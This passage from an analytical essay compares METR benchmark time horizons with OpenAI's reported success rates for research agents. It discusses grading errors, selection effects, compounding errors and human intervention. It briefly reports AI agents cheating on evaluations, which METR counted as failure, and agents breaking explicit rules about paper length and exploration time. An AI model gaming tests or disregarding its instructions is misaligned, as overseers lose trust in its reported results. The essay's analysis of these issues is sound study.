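This calculation matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since he adjusted the data and it uses the unadjusted numbers. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Moving the two October percentages by one point each, in opposite directions, changes the 80% horizon to 9 or 25 minutes, depending on which one rises. Still, it is reasonable to infer a horizon of minutes rather than hours from what OpenAI reported.

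The 50% horizon is much less pessimistic. It grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 131-day doubling time. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure, was 11.3 hours, about five times the 2.2 hours implied for October. OpenAI's staff had newer models by October, so the like-for-like gap may be closer to tenfold, which is still large but far smaller than 33-fold.

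Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In the rough check, the 80% horizon also hardly moved. The agents got much better at long tasks but apparently still failed a fair number of short ones, and explaining the gap requires asking why.

### Whose hours?

The two kinds of horizon may measure human time differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) specifies that METR's times are for people new to the particular task, while OpenAI refers only to the estimated time a human would take. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for a researcher who already knows the code, it would give the same piece of work a much shorter time than METR would.

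Naam accepts that an expert in the exact area may be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmer. A tenfold difference would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, and would account for most or all of the gap at 50%. But if the classifier's estimates were based on a capable newcomer, as METR's are, this correction would not apply.

Nobody timed a person doing these requests, so some of the estimates are also bound to be wrong. For example, if 15% of the tasks in the ten-minute group actually take longer than estimated, and agents succeed at 30% of those and 95% of the rest, the group's success rate is 85%. Some easy tasks will also be placed in the long groups and raise those groups' success rates. These errors make success seem to depend less on task length than it does, and they lower the 80% horizon.

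### Requests that fail at any length

Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to how long they take. The researcher may have left out something essential or asked for the impossible, or a tool may have been down. Lee points out that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about how good the work was. Benchmark designers deliberately remove most of these problems.

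Even a modest share of such failures greatly shortens the 80% horizon. If 10% of requests fail whatever the agent does, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. The table shows the effect for METR's curve with a steepness, *β*, of 0.6.

| Requests that fail at any length | 80% horizon, as a share of the original | 50% horizon, as a share of the original |
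|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 62% | 84% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 15% | 10% | 55% |
| 17.5% | 3% | 49% |
| 20% | none | 43% |

If 17.5% of requests fail regardless of length, the 80% horizon shrinks to about a thirty-second of its original length, close to Naam's gap, while the 50% horizon only halves. With a steeper curve (*β* of 1), a failure rate of about 19% produces the same gap. If 20% of requests fail this way, there is no 80% horizon, however good the agent is.

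Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and tool faults, so these problems can explain that gap only if his adjustment was too small. But even a small shortfall would matter a lot. If 10% of requests still failed for these reasons after his adjustment, and human times differed tenfold, the combined effect would be a 32-fold gap. He describes no such adjustment for Google's nine-minute figure.

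Errors by the classifier have a similar effect. If it wrongly labels 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, an agent that succeeds 87.5% of the time appears to succeed only 80%. At a true rate of 46%, the same errors change the measured rate by less than one percentage point. Such an error rate is plausible, because language models had trouble telling good runs from faulty ones in the annotated set that Rahman and colleagues studied.

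### People choose what to hand over

A benchmark uses the same tasks in every attempt, but researchers choose which of their own tasks to give an agent, partly based on how earlier ones went. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, all of the same length. If nine in ten of the tasks researchers delegate at first are routine, the success rate is 74%. If they then grow more ambitious and delegate equal numbers of each, it drops to 50%, although the agents are just as good as before.

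Success rates can also rise if researchers learn which tasks agents handle badly and stop delegating them. OpenAI noted in its September report that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common, which would tend to hold success rates down. It warned with its November figures that changes in delegation might have raised success rates.

This choice may matter even for very short tasks. A researcher may not bother to ask for help with a problem they can fix in five minutes, but may hand over a small bug they don't understand. The short requests in the records could then be harder than the short tasks in a benchmark, because nobody had a reason to leave easy tasks out of the benchmark. OpenAI's figures don't show how often this happens.

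Agents with low success rates can still be useful. In an internal survey described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Someone who can quickly recognize a bad result may benefit from delegating a task even if the agent fails at it half the time.

### How much is compounding?

METR's long tasks also require many steps, and early mistakes can spoil later work, so compounding errors already lower the time horizons measured on the benchmark. Compounding can help explain the gap between benchmarks and practice only if errors build up faster in real work, for example because mistakes take longer to notice.

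In OpenAI's two groups, success falls with task length, but more slowly than the simple model predicts. With a constant hazard rate, the October success rate of 46% in the shorter group would fall to its square, 21%, in the longer group, but the actual rate was 35%. In March, the predicted rate was 5% and the actual rate was 13%. Differences in difficulty between tasks may explain this, as with METR's data. Selection may also contribute, if researchers delegate an eight-hour task only when they expect it to go well.

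The differences between kinds of work are consistent with compounding errors. Monitoring a training run consists largely of repeated checks, and a mistake in one need not affect the next. In a program that serves a model to users, the parts have to work together, so an early design mistake can ruin the rest. But OpenAI did not match these tasks by length or difficulty, and agents may know less about serving code.

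Differences in human times, failures unrelated to task length, and classification errors could together account for all of Naam's gap or much less of it, since nobody has measured them separately. If experts were only twice as fast as METR's timed workers and Naam's other adjustments were right, a gap of about 16-fold would remain at OpenAI, and faster compounding of errors would be one of several possible explanations. The gap is good evidence that benchmark horizons do not transfer directly to office work, but poor evidence of how quickly errors accumulate there.

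### Work that passes and work that people accept

Automated grading checks only what somebody thought to test, and the agents METR evaluated did much worse when METR judged their output as a whole. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If reviewers rejected half of the work that passed its tests, an 80% success rate would become 40%, and the agent would have no 80% horizon, even though its work was the same.

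This kind of failure can happen without errors building up. Code can be unacceptable because it lacks documentation or is hard to maintain, and those faults may be present from the first line. To find out whether errors compounded, researchers have to examine the runs as well as the judgments of the final code.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases where researchers gave frontier agents the main research questions from an unpublished AI paper, as written down by its authors. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The researchers then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs.

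The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The agents ran AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the same problems that the experts later did, and responded by adding caveats to their findings. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

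An early choice therefore shaped nearly a week of work, much as the misread date shaped the trip. The agents had evidence that something was wrong, as in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, and they had the time and money to start again. Testing whether the agents could propose a good research question would not have revealed this problem, because they did propose some, and neither would testing whether they could criticize a draft.

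There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' versions. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. The agents broke explicit rules about paper length and exploration time, so part of the problem was a failure to follow instructions rather than an early mistake that grew.

### When a person steps in

The agents in that experiment had no one to tell them on the second day that they had abandoned the wrong idea. OpenAI's researchers can correct their agents in this way, and in September the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours doesn't necessarily contradict this claim, because it is for agents working alone, while OpenAI's definition specifies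 that the intern works under human direction.

A person who corrects an error early also prevents the errors that would have followed from it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin the task, and a researcher fixes 80% of these mistakes before they do harm. The chance of an uncorrected mistake is then 0.2% per step.

| Steps | Success without help | Success with help | Successes that involved an intervention |
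|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 33% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 55% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 80% |
| 400 | 2% | 45% | 96% |

At 100 steps, more than half of the successes involve an intervention, as in OpenAI's longer tasks. The agent fails almost two times in three on its own, though someone who saw only the 82% success rate would think it was fairly reliable. Help also makes the effect of length look smaller. Going from 100 to 200 steps lowers success by less than a fifth with a researcher watching, and by nearly two-thirds without one.

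People sometimes intervene when an agent does not need rescuing. A researcher may supply a missing file, ask for an extra chart, or interrupt an agent that would have corrected itself. If 60 of 100 tasks succeed and people intervened in 33 of those 60, then between 27 and 60 would have succeeded without intervention, assuming that no intervention caused a task to fail. The records alone are not enough to narrow this range.

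Researchers tend to step in when a run is going badly, so leaving out the runs where somebody intervened would make the agent look better than it is. Counting every intervention as a failure would make it look worse than it is. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a study early. Their standard methods assume that those who leave have the same prospects as those who stay, which probably isn't true of runs that needed intervention.

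The amount of human help can also change. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. It also reports that two-thirds had four or more agents working at once at peak times. People with that many agents can't watch each one as closely. In the example, if the researcher caught only 40% of the mistakes instead of 80%, success on a 100-step task would fall from 82% to 55%, even if the agent stayed the same.

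A company could measure how much human help contributes to an agent's success by saving the run whenever someone steps in and letting a copy continue without help. If the copy succeeded, the agent had not needed the help. This would work for code in an isolated environment, where the copy can do no damage. It would be harder for an agent that sends emails or spends money, because both versions would affect the same people and accounts.
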